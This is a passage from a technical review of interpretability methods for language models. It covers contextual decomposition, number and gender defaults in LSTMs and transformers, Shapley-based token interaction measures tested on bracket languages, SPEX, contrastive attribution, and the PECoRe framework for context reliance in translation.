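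These tests use human labels as the standard, so they measure plausibility. Comparing single-word scores with the coefficients of a simple word-counting classifier also measures plausibility. The correlation was 0.76 on film reviews. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) rejected that comparison in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* because such a classifier ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use.

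They wanted a task where the correct attribution is known, so they trained LSTMs with one hidden unit each to read a sequence of numbers and add two marked ones. The correct scores are the two marked numbers, and contextual decomposition recovered them almost perfectly. Contextual decomposition failed when the task was to subtract the second number from the first. Its scores should have had a correlation near 1 with the first number and near −1 with the second, but the average correlations over 50 networks were −0.26 and −0.50. Gradient times input reached 0.98 and −0.99.

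Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on order, so the network has to use its gates to remember which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates saturate, meaning they sit so close to 0 or 1 that the division of the sigmoid becomes inaccurate. Agreement also depends on gates, so the failure on subtraction matters for language. But Arras and colleagues tested only the 2018 version. One method that passed the test gives all the credit for a product to the source and none to the gate. An earlier paper on that method inspired the products that Jumelet and colleagues added in the 2019 version, which might therefore do better at subtraction.

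The 2018 version performed well on real text. Arras and colleagues removed up to three of the highest-scoring words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal counts as 0 and removal guided by occlusion, a form of blank-out, counts as 100. Contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient times input 66, although gradient times input had ranked higher on subtraction.

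### Default reasoning about number

Jumelet and colleagues apply the generalised method to a two-layer LSTM that others had trained on Wikipedia. Their main test uses sentences like "The boys near the car greet", with every combination of singular and plural for the subject and the attractor. They compute β for the subject, discard γ, and check whether the remaining score still favours the correct verb form.

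| Subject, attractor | Full model | Subject alone | Intercepts alone | Subject without intercept products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

With the intercepts alone, the model predicts the singular verb almost every time, whatever the subject, so accuracy is 98.8% in one row and 0.0% in another. The contribution of a plural subject alone always outweighs the intercepts. Discarding the rest of the sentence even improves accuracy for plural subjects, because it removes the attractor.

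Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the network predicts a singular verb unless the input contains evidence for a plural one. The contributions of individual words fit this account. Plural verbs get most of their score from the subject, while singular verbs also get some of theirs from words that have no grammatical number.

The model defaults to singular verbs even though the plural verbs in the test were more than five times as common as the singular ones in the training text. The decoder intercept reflects this frequency and is higher on average for plural verbs, so the preference for the singular must come from inside the LSTM. A possible explanation is that English uses the same form for the plural and the infinitive. If the count includes "to greet" and "will greet", it is a poor measure of which form usually follows a noun.

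The scores in the table include the decoder intercept, which favours the plural and so lowers the scores of singular subjects. Without it, the accuracy of the subject alone rises from 93.0% to 99.7% with a singular attractor and from 90.3% to 99.3% with a plural one. When the gate intercepts' products are removed as well, the accuracy is still 88.7% and 83.5%, respectively, so singular nouns evidently carry information about number. The results support a default in the intercepts, but not the stronger idea that the network marks only plural nouns.

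### "He" and "she"

In the experiment on gender, the network can continue a sentence such as "The father likes the woman, because" with "he" or "she". Either pronoun would be grammatical, so accuracy doesn't measure whether the network has linked the pronoun to the right person. Jumelet and colleagues instead measured how much each noun contributed to each pronoun. Male nouns contributed more to "he" and female nouns more to "she", and the effect was stronger for female nouns.

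They also ran a version with occupations that are only stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each figure below is the share of sentences, out of about 500, in which the full model gives "he" a higher score than "she".

| Subject, object | Unambiguous nouns | Stereotyped occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100% | 100% |
| Male, female | 58.6% | 94.6% |
| Female, male | 37.0% | 88.8% |
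| Female, female | 1.2% | 84.6% |

When both nouns are unambiguously female, the model nearly always chooses "she". When both are stereotypically female occupations, it chooses "he" in 84.6% of cases. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats stereotypically male occupations as male but does not treat stereotypically female ones as female.

Part of the masculine default comes from the decoder intercept, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". All else equal, this difference of 1.66 would make "he" about five times as probable (e^1.66 ≈ 5.3). "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text, so most of this difference may reflect frequency. But even without the decoder intercept, the gate intercepts favour "he" in 92% to 98% of the sentences with unambiguous nouns.

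The contribution of words like "nurse" is harder to interpret. In sentences with two stereotypically female occupations, the subject alone favours "he" in 92.8% of cases, and in 75.6% when the decoder intercept is excluded. But the subject's β includes products with the gate intercepts, which favour "he" whatever the noun. Jumelet and colleagues removed those products in the number experiment but not in this one, so the figures don't show whether the network associates these nouns with "he" or treats them as neutral and defaults to "he".

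### How much depends on the settings

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, found that the method's two parts added up to the network's logits with an average error below 0.001%. They also point out that this check does not detect errors in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. Changing the words outside the phrase can change the phrase's own part. In the tanh example, a phrase that supplies 2 gets 0.60 if something else supplies 1, but 0.96 if nothing else is there.

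The order of the inputs also makes a large difference. Jumelet and colleagues first used the 2018 rule, which always puts the intercept first, and discovered its effect only after reviewers had read the paper. They published both sets of results. The figures below are for the subject without intercept products.

| Sentence | Intercept first | All orders |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, no attractor | 7.7% | 69.7% |
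| Plural subject, no attractor | 65.7% | 100% |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 14.3% | 60.5% |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 82.7% | 100% |

Putting the intercept first attributes more to the intercepts and less to the words, so removing the intercepts' products removes much more. For simple singular sentences, accuracy is 7.7% under one rule and 69.7% under the other, with the same network and sentences.

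Jumelet and colleagues say that the change did not qualitatively affect their conclusions. That is true of the main pattern, since singular sentences depend more on the intercepts under both rules. But they also write that the network strongly prefers plural verbs without intercept products. It does choose the plural in 92% of the simple singular sentences with the intercept first, but it chooses the singular in about 70% of them with all orders, which they consider the better rule. The claim therefore seems to be left over from the earlier results.

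No experiment in the paper changes the network itself. Even for the "subject alone" results, the LSTM read the whole sentence, and the method then discarded part of the result. Finding out whether the network would produce singular verbs if it lost the information about the subject's number would require an intervention.

### The singular default in transformers

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) suggested that the transformer GPT-2 may encode plural verbs as the default. They divided the probability of the correct verb form by that of the incorrect one, and this ratio was higher for plural subjects in every type of sentence they tried. They credited Jumelet and colleagues with finding the same in LSTMs, although Jumelet and colleagues had found a singular default.

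A high ratio for plural subjects is compatible with either a singular or a plural default. If plural subjects provide a stronger signal than singular ones, they will have the higher ratio even if the model defaults to the singular when there is no signal. A general preference for common verb forms would also raise the ratio for plural subjects.

Attractors provide a better test. If only the plural needs evidence, a plural attractor should cause more errors than a singular one. The LSTM fits this prediction, with 87.2% accuracy for singular subjects with plural attractors and 92.0% for plural subjects with singular attractors. *diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020), which describes a software library that extends the decomposition to any architecture, reports results for three transformers on the same sentences. BERT and RoBERTa also fit the prediction, scoring 93.3% and 96.7%, and 84.7% and 90.6%, in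 the same order. DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, shows the opposite pattern, with 91.1% and 85.3%.

Jumelet also reports results for sentences where the attractor is a name, as in "The athletes above Barbara approve". The LSTM's accuracy falls to 68.9% on these and DistilRoBERTa's to 32.4%. A singular default would not by itself explain why a name lowers accuracy so much more than a singular noun like "car" does.

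*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) gives clearer support from a larger set of models. It measures how surprising an ungrammatical verb is to transformers, as in "The slogan on the posters were". A plural attractor such as "posters" made the wrong verb 2.4 bits less surprising, or about five times as probable. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, the effect was 2.0 bits smaller, though most of the models still showed some attraction to the singular noun.

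*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, November 2026) used interventions, which the LSTM work lacked. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a short list of active features, to find features that differ between singular and plural subjects and affect the verb. In Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the features found in the word embeddings were active for plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, was active for singular nouns. In Pythia, a feature near the output promotes singular verbs by default, and plural subjects affect the verb mainly by suppressing this feature.

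They then replaced the feature's value for a plural subject with its value in the matching singular sentence, and did the reverse for singular subjects. For subjects followed by a relative clause, the table shows how far changing the strongest feature in each model moved the verb preference towards that of the matching sentence.

| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
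|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 69% |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural feature from a plural noun works much better than adding it to a singular one, as expected if the singular is the default. In Llama, adding it works better. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that all three models mark the plural and leave the singular as the default. The evidence is good for Pythia and Gemma, but for Llama it is mostly the shortage of singular features, which is uncertain evidence because an autoencoder can split or miss features.

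These transformer studies all concern grammatical number. The evidence for a masculine default comes from LSTMs. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a second LSTM. Since the decoder's preference for "he" roughly matches the relative frequency of "he" and "she" in the training text, a model trained on other text could have a weaker preference, or none.

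## Interactions between tokens and grammatical structure

A list of single-token scores cannot show which tokens belong together. Suppose a network reads a string of brackets and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In both "([])" and "()[]", blanking any one bracket lowers the output from 1 to 0, so every bracket scores 1, even though the first bracket's partner comes last in one string and second in the other. Single-token scores can miss grammatical relations between words in the same way, so several methods score pairs or larger groups of tokens instead.

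Jumelet (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* that in 1925 Fisher's analysis of variance separated main effects, which come from one variable alone, from interaction effects. This method describes a whole population, but explaining a prediction requires the interactions within a single input.

### Scoring a pair

Jumelet and Zuidema treat each interaction method as a combination of two choices: how to remove tokens, and how to measure the effect. As before, v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present. The main measures are:

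- Group ablation: v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except i and j). It is blank-out for two tokens at once.
- Archipelago: first test which pairs have a non-additive effect and cluster them into sets. Then score each set by the output when only that set is present, minus the output when every token is replaced.
- Shapley interaction index: a weighted average of Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) over every set T that leaves out i and j.
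- Shapley-Taylor index: the same average with different weights.
- Hessian: the squared second derivative (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)². A variant multiplies the second derivative by the inputs.
- Integrated Hessians: integrated gradients applied to their own output, which gives i's contribution to j's contribution.

The difference Δ(T) is the effect of adding both tokens to T, minus the effects of adding each alone. The two Shapley indices weight the sets T differently. In the ordinary index, T is the set of tokens that come before the pair in a random ordering that treats i and j as a single unit, so its weight is |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. In the Taylor variant, i and j are ordered separately and T is the set of tokens that come before both, so its weight is 2 |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!, which favours smaller sets.

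Three small games show what these measures can detect. Two come from the discussion of Shapley values, and in the third, each token adds 0.5 to the output. Each token's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three games. The derivative-based rows use the smooth versions AB, A + B − AB and (A + B)/2, with inputs of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Score for the pair | Both needed | Either suffices | Each adds half |
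|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Archipelago | 1 | 1 | Tokens stay separate |
| Either Shapley index | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hessian, squared | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Group ablation gives the same score in every game, including the one without any interaction, so it measures the pair's total importance. The squared Hessian detects an interaction but loses its sign, which distinguishes two tokens that have an effect only together from two that duplicate each other.

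The Taylor variant also makes the scores add up, by scoring each single token by the change it causes when added to an empty input. The two token scores and the interaction score sum to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 when both tokens are needed, and to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when either suffices.

All of these measures except the Hessian and its variant need a baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema tried fixed baselines, complete strings taken from the data, and symbols sampled with or without regard to the remaining tokens. Many of the combinations of measure and baseline were new.

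### Models that have to know the rules

Testing an interaction method requires a model whose interactions are already known. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained one-layer LSTMs and transformers with 20 hidden units to distinguish the well-formed strings of an artificial language from minimally corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data and held-out strings. They argue that only a network that follows the grammar can do this, so a faithful method should give its highest scores to symbols that depend on each other in the grammar.

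The simplest language contains strings whose first two symbols are identical and whose other symbols are random. The main language contains strings of up to 20 brackets, of two types, nested up to four deep. These bracket strings were corrupted by changing one bracket to any of the other three.

A network could also reach 100% by counting brackets and ignoring their order, because changing one bracket always upsets the balance between opening and closing brackets of some type. The networks probably did track the nesting, though, because some methods found the brackets' partners almost without error. A counting network would treat the two closing brackets in "(())" as interchangeable, so no method could reliably find the first bracket's partner.

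### Average Relative Rank

Jumelet and Zuidema use Average Relative Rank to summarise how well a method recovers the partners. They rank the scores in each token's row from 0 for the lowest to N − 1 for the highest, where N is the number of tokens. They then divide the partner's rank by N − 1 and average over all tokens that have a partner. The average is 1 if the partner always has the highest score and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

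Take the string "([])" and suppose a method produces these scores:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Partner | Partner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st bracket | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4th | 3 |
| 2nd bracket | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3rd | 3 |
| 3rd bracket | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2nd | 2 |
| 4th bracket | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1st | 3 |

The third bracket interacts most with the fourth, which is a mistake. The Average Relative Rank is (3/3 + 3/3 + 2/3 + 3/3) / 4 = 0.92.

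The same mistake lowers the score less in a longer string. With 20 brackets, a method that ranks the correct partner second still scores 18/19, or about 0.95. A method could therefore score above 0.9 on long strings without ever ranking the correct partner first.

### Results on artificial languages

The published figures are for LSTMs, and the transformers gave similar results. For brackets, the scores depend at least as much on the baseline as on the measure:

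| Method | Zero embedding | Swapped bracket type | Well-formed strings | Sampled regardless of the rest | Sampled to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – |
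| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – |

The plain Hessian scored 0.413, which is worse than chance.

A neutral baseline probably does badly here because every bracket is essential. If the network rejects any string with a gap, it outputs 1 only when all the brackets are present. Every pair of brackets then has the same interaction, so the scores cannot distinguish matching pairs from other pairs.

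Swapping bracket types avoids this. Changing the inner pair of "([])" to round brackets gives "(())", which is still well-formed. Changing the types of the first two brackets gives "[(])", which is not. For a network that recognises brackets perfectly, the Shapley interaction index is 1.33 for each matching pair and 0.33 for every other pair. But designing this baseline requires already knowing which symbols go together, and Jumelet and Zuidema concede that it is unclear how it would carry over to natural language.

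Group ablation's perfect score of 1.000 is odd because its formula should rank partners last. Swapping a matching pair leaves the output at 1, so the pair scores 0, while a mismatched pair scores 1. In the experiment, a small fall in output seems to have counted as a strong interaction, which is sensible for this baseline but the reverse of the usual reading.

On the simplest language, Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each scored 1.00 with one of the baselines. Integrated Hessians reached this score with baselines drawn from well-formed strings (and 0.31 with corrupted ones), and Archipelago with corrupted strings (and 0.24 with well-formed ones). On brackets and on a third language, made of palindromes, neither method came close to 1 with any baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail to recover the right interactions is therefore too strong for the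 simplest language.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema next used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which interactions it uses, so they compared the scores with a dependency parse, in which every word except the root has a parent that it grammatically depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, "sugar" is the parent of the first "the". They checked how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked.

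| Method | Zero embedding | Padding symbol | Sampled single words | Sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The best score was 0.757, which in a nine-word sentence would put the parent in about third place on average. The zero embedding, among the worst baselines for brackets, was the best here for three of the four methods. With joint sampling, group ablation scored at chance.

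Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either the results on artificial languages don't predict how the methods behave on a large language model, or they do, and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than one might expect. The second interpretation could explain low scores, but it doesn't easily explain scores that rose. With the zero embedding, the Shapley interaction index rose from 0.555 on brackets to 0.746 on English. If the methods worked equally well in both settings and RoBERTa just used less syntax, the scores should have moved towards 0.5. So the first interpretation is probably at least partly right.

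The comparison is imperfect, though, because the English experiments sampled replacements from simple word counts in 100,000 sentences, which is much cruder than sampling from a tiny language whose strings can all be listed. They also omitted the baseline that samples words to fit the rest of the sentence, which had done best on brackets among the baselines that need no knowledge of the rules. A parse is also only one guess at what RoBERTa computes. Sentences with higher Average Relative Ranks were only slightly more likely to get a high acceptability score from the model (a correlation of 0.14), which could mean that RoBERTa relies little on these relations or that the methods measure them badly.

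They call the wider difficulty the attribution generalisation problem: evidence that a method is faithful on a small, controlled model may not carry over to a large one trained on natural language. This is hard to escape because large models lack the known rules that make toy models useful as tests.

In the thesis, Jumelet also tries to narrow the gap by making the artificial language more realistic. Jumelet extracted a grammar with more than 2 million rules from automatically parsed text, generated a corpus from it and trained language models on that corpus. A probe could read each word's part of speech from one of these models with about 90% accuracy. The generated text still lacks some properties of real English, and Jumelet leaves testing the interaction methods on these models to future work. Jumelet also writes that the focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal", since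 methods that examine a model's components have advanced a great deal since the project began in 2021 and may have fewer problems with faithfulness.

### Syntax or distance?

Words are often next to their grammatical parents, so a method that only gave neighbouring words high scores would beat chance on the RoBERTa test. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, controlled for this in GPT-2 and BERT. They used a sampled version of the Shapley-Taylor index and found that interactions weaken steadily as two tokens get further apart and as the pair gets further from the token the model is predicting.

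They then grouped pairs with the same two distances and, within each group, correlated the strength of interaction with the number of steps between the two words in the parse. A negative correlation means that grammatically closer words interact more. For GPT-2, the statistically significant correlations were all negative, between −0.05 and −0.09. For BERT, they ranged from −0.09 to 0.04.

Singhvi and colleagues call the GPT-2 correlation strong, but a rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. The consistent sign suggests that the effect is real, but it is so small that syntax appears to explain very little about which tokens interact.

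*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reached the opposite conclusion. It reported the strong link with syntax for masked models like BERT but not for autoregressive ones like GPT-2. The 2025 version estimates the scores differently and uses inputs of 20 tokens instead of 50, but it doesn't discuss the reversal. It would be unwise to rely on either claim until someone reproduces it.

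The result for idioms is more convincing. In both models, tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more than other pairs at the same distances. The effect was larger for expressions like "close call", whose meanings do not follow from their words, than for ones like "near miss", whose words keep their ordinary meanings. Frequent co-occurrence alone would not explain that difference. These results are still correlations, and the study did not intervene on the models to test whether the interactions affect how the models handle idioms.

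### The cost of considering every subset

Calculating the Shapley indices exactly takes as much computation as calculating the Shapley value, so Jumelet and Zuidema limited their English sentences to 14 tokens. A sentence of that length already requires 2¹⁴ = 16,384 outputs.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) made much longer inputs feasible with *SPEX*, which relies on most interactions being close to zero. It represents the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of tokens:

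f(m) = Σ (−1)^(number of tokens in S that are present) × F(S)

where m records which tokens are present and the sum runs over every set S. In the game where both tokens are needed, F is 0.25 for the pair, and in the game where either suffices it is −0.25. These are Fourier coefficients, and SPEX finds the large ones without checking every set:

1. Choose patterns of masked tokens that merge the coefficients of many sets into a small number of sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one of them.
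2. Shift the patterns and record how each sum changes sign. The changes work like a message sent over a noisy line, and an error-correcting code recovers from them which set the large coefficient belongs to.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far and repeat.

This method handles around 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction methods were limited to about 20. For 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs of the model, while testing every possible subset would take about 10³⁰ runs.

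One example from Kang and colleagues is a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX finds the double negative. In another example, GPT-4o mini gives the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, and rewording the puzzle without those words would be an easy way to check.

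The follow-up, *ProxySPEX* by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), needs about a tenth as many runs. It assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three tokens interact strongly, smaller groups of them usually do too. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The evidence for the hierarchy comes from 20 samples of film reviews and image captions, in which more than 80% of the smaller groups within the strongest interactions were also among the strongest.

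Bracket matching shows where this assumption can fail. With the swapped-bracket baseline, a perfect recogniser of "([])" has nonzero Fourier coefficients for each matching pair and for all four brackets together, but not for any single bracket. A decision tree splits on one token at a time, so it has no single-bracket effect to guide its first split. The mask symbol that ProxySPEX uses would restore the single-bracket effects, but if the network rejects every string that contains a mask, the scores again don't show which brackets match.

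*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also fits trees, but it calculates the trees' Shapley interactions exactly and can then estimate a correction for what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, its estimates had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The correction helps mostly when there are fewer than about 30 inputs. With more inputs, it often adds more noise than it removes, especially for groups of three or more inputs.

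None of this solves the attribution generalisation problem. Thies and colleagues measure error as the distance from the exact Shapley interactions, which already depend on the baseline. SPEX and ProxySPEX use "faithfulness" to mean how well the interactions they find predict the model's output on randomly masked inputs. This check is useful, and on long inputs both methods can do better on it than single-token scores, but it tests the model on text with many gaps, which may not show how the model handles ordinary sentences.

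Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human annotations on questions that require combining facts from several sentences. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations list which sentences matter but not how those sentences combine, so agreement with them cannot confirm that SPEX found the right interaction.

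## Reliance on context in machine translation

To translate "Are they at the hotel?" into French, a model has to choose between "elles", for an all-female group, and "ils", for any other group. The English sentence doesn't show which is correct, but an earlier sentence may. Finding out whether the model used that earlier sentence requires identifying which words of the translation depended on the context (the preceding sentences and their translations) and which context words they depended on. Most tests of attribution skip the first step because the researcher decides in advance which word to explain. PECoRe, a framework from Groningen and Tilburg, covers both steps and builds on contrastive attribution.

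### Explaining one word instead of another

An ordinary attribution score explains why a model predicted a word out of its whole vocabulary. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argued that this combines too many decisions. For example, when GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

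Contrastive attribution, which ALTI-Logit applies to "has" and "have", compares the target word with a named alternative, called the foil. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" counts in favour of "barking". With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. Gradient methods need only a small change: they differentiate q(t) − q(f) instead of q(t), where q(t) and q(f) are the model's outputs for the target and the foil. For erasure, the score of token i becomes

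[q(t | x) − q(t | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)]

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on twelve kinds of sentence pair from BLiMP, using GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores generally identified the word that determines the grammatical choice better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between that word and the prediction. This is encouraging for translation, where the deciding word may be several sentences back, although the test measures plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect to matter, rather than whether the model relied on that word.

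Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found a weakness in contrastive scores based on probabilities. If the foil is much less probable than the target, its probability can change only slightly, so the contrastive score is almost the same as the ordinary one. They instead track the target's share of the combined probability, p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)).

Suppose "barking" has a probability of 0.30 and "crying" 0.05. Erasing "dog" changes these to 0.10 and 0.08, and erasing "from" changes them to 0.05 and 0.01.

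| Erased word | Ordinary score | Contrastive difference | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| from | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The contrastive difference scores "dog" only slightly higher than "from". The change in share gives "from" a score near zero, because "from" supports both verbs about equally. Using logits would have a similar effect, giving "dog" 1.57 and "from" 0.18, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio p(t)/p(f). Yin and Neubig's definition allows logits, so the weakness comes from the choice of output rather than from contrastive attribution itself.

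Conti and colleagues studied speech translation, where a model has to choose a masculine or feminine form for words describing the speaker. In English-to-French translation, the contrastive differences correlated at 0.93 with ordinary scores, compared with 0.33 for the share-based scores. When they deleted the 5% of the audio with the highest share-based scores, more than 70% of the feminine words that the model still produced in either form became masculine. Deletion turned at most about 30% of masculine words feminine, which would fit a masculine default like the one Jumelet and colleagues found in LSTMs.

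### How PECoRe works

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, introduced PECoRe, which has five steps:

1. Translate the sentence with its context and keep the result, for example "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?"
2. Remove the context, feed the model the same translation word by word, and record the probabilities it assigns at each position. If it could choose freely, the model might write "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?", and the two translations would not line up.
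3. Compare the probabilities with and without context at each position.
4. Select the words where the difference stands out from the rest of the sentence.
5. Attribute the shift at each selected word to the context words, and keep those with outstanding scores.

The result is a list of pairs, such as "elles" and the feminine noun it depended on.

Forcing the model to follow the same translation also separates words that depend directly on the context from words that follow from earlier parts of the translation. In "elles sont retournées" (they returned), both the pronoun and the participle are feminine. Once the model has been given "elles", it no longer needs the context to get the participle's ending right, so PECoRe tends to select only the pronoun.

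The usual baseline problem is less serious when removing context than when removing single tokens, because Sarti and colleagues trained their models on sentences with zero to four preceding sentences. The training data therefore included inputs without context.

Suppose that after "Sont-" the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.8 and "ils" 0.2 with context, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of each word's ratio and averages these, weighted by the probabilities with context:

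KL = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Two simpler metrics use only the probability of the word in the translation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, and 0.5 would mean no effect. Pointwise contextual cross-mutual information (P-CXMI) is based on the logarithm of 0.8/0.1, which is 2.08.

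KL divergence can detect changes that both simpler metrics miss. If the chosen word's probability stays at 0.5 while context swaps the probabilities of two alternatives, 0.1 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.42.

In the main tests, PECoRe selects words that score more than one standard deviation above the mean for their sentence. Because this threshold is relative to the sentence, a selected word may still have depended very little on context. For example, if four words have divergences of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, PECoRe selects the last one, although the context hardly affected any of them.

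For the last step, Sarti and colleagues take the gradient with respect to each context word and use its length as the score. They tried taking the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities of the chosen word, and of the KL divergence. The first option gives the same result as the ordinary gradient for "elles", because the run without context doesn't contain the context words, so the subtracted probability doesn't depend on them and its gradient is zero. The KL version does use the run without context. It weights the gradient of each vocabulary item's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between that item's probabilities with and without context, so words whose probabilities shifted a lot count for more.

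### Agreement with annotators

Sarti and colleagues needed translations in which people had marked both the context-dependent word and the cues for it. *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) had introduced SCAT, a dataset of about 14,000 translations in which professional translators marked the words that helped them choose French pronouns. Sarti and colleagues checked its test set by hand and kept 250 examples with a cue in an earlier sentence, a set they call SCAT+. They also used 400 handcrafted examples from DiscEval-MT, which test either pronouns or word senses, such as whether "bow" is a weapon ("arc") or a ribbon ("ruban").

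They used two sizes of OpusMT, a translation model for a single pair of languages, and mBART-50, a larger multilingual model. They trained all three to use context, partly on other examples from SCAT. The table gives the results for OpusMT Large as shares of all translations.

| Test set | Correct before training | Correct after training | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
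| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DiscEval-MT, word senses | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

On SCAT+, the trained model translated 83% of the ambiguous pronouns correctly, but it got 25% of all the pronouns right even without context. In those cases, it may have defaulted to the masculine.

KL divergence was the best metric overall for selecting context-dependent words. The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI also agreed well with annotators on translations that were correct only with context, but less well on the full test sets, especially for word senses. Sarti and colleagues also tested the share of the total gradient that falls on the context, but it did poorly. Context can evidently have a strong influence on a prediction without changing which word the model predicts.

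To test the attribution step alone, they gave it the words that annotators had marked as context-dependent. They compared the two gradient methods with average attention weights and with the single attention head that agreed best with the annotators on each dataset. That head is an optimistic comparison, since choosing it requires the annotations. The gradient methods were the most reliable across datasets, though agreement varied widely from one example to the next.

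Agreement fell when the attribution step started from the words that KL divergence had selected. It fell more on the two pronoun datasets, which most resembled the training data, and it fell most for the best attention head. Tests that supply the right word to explain therefore overstate how well the whole procedure works.

Some of the apparent errors were reasonable, though. In one SCAT+ example, PECoRe selected "votre", the formal word for "your", because the earlier French sentences used the formal "vous". This counted as a mistake because the annotators had marked only gendered pronouns. Sarti and colleagues therefore treat their scores for the selection step as a lower bound.

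### A mob of market women

Sarti and colleagues also ran PECoRe on unannotated Wikipedia passages. In one, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence describes how "they" travelled in a carriage. "They" means the king and Madam Elizabeth, so the correct French pronoun is "ils". OpusMT Large wrote "ils" without context but "elles" with it. PECoRe traced "elles" to the French phrase for the mob of market women, so the model had apparently taken "they" to mean the women.

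Comparing the two runs shows that the context caused this error. The evidence that the mention of the market women caused it is weaker, because it comes only from gradients and because Madam Elizabeth could also be the source of the feminine. An easy check would be to change "women" to "men" in the context and translate the passage again.

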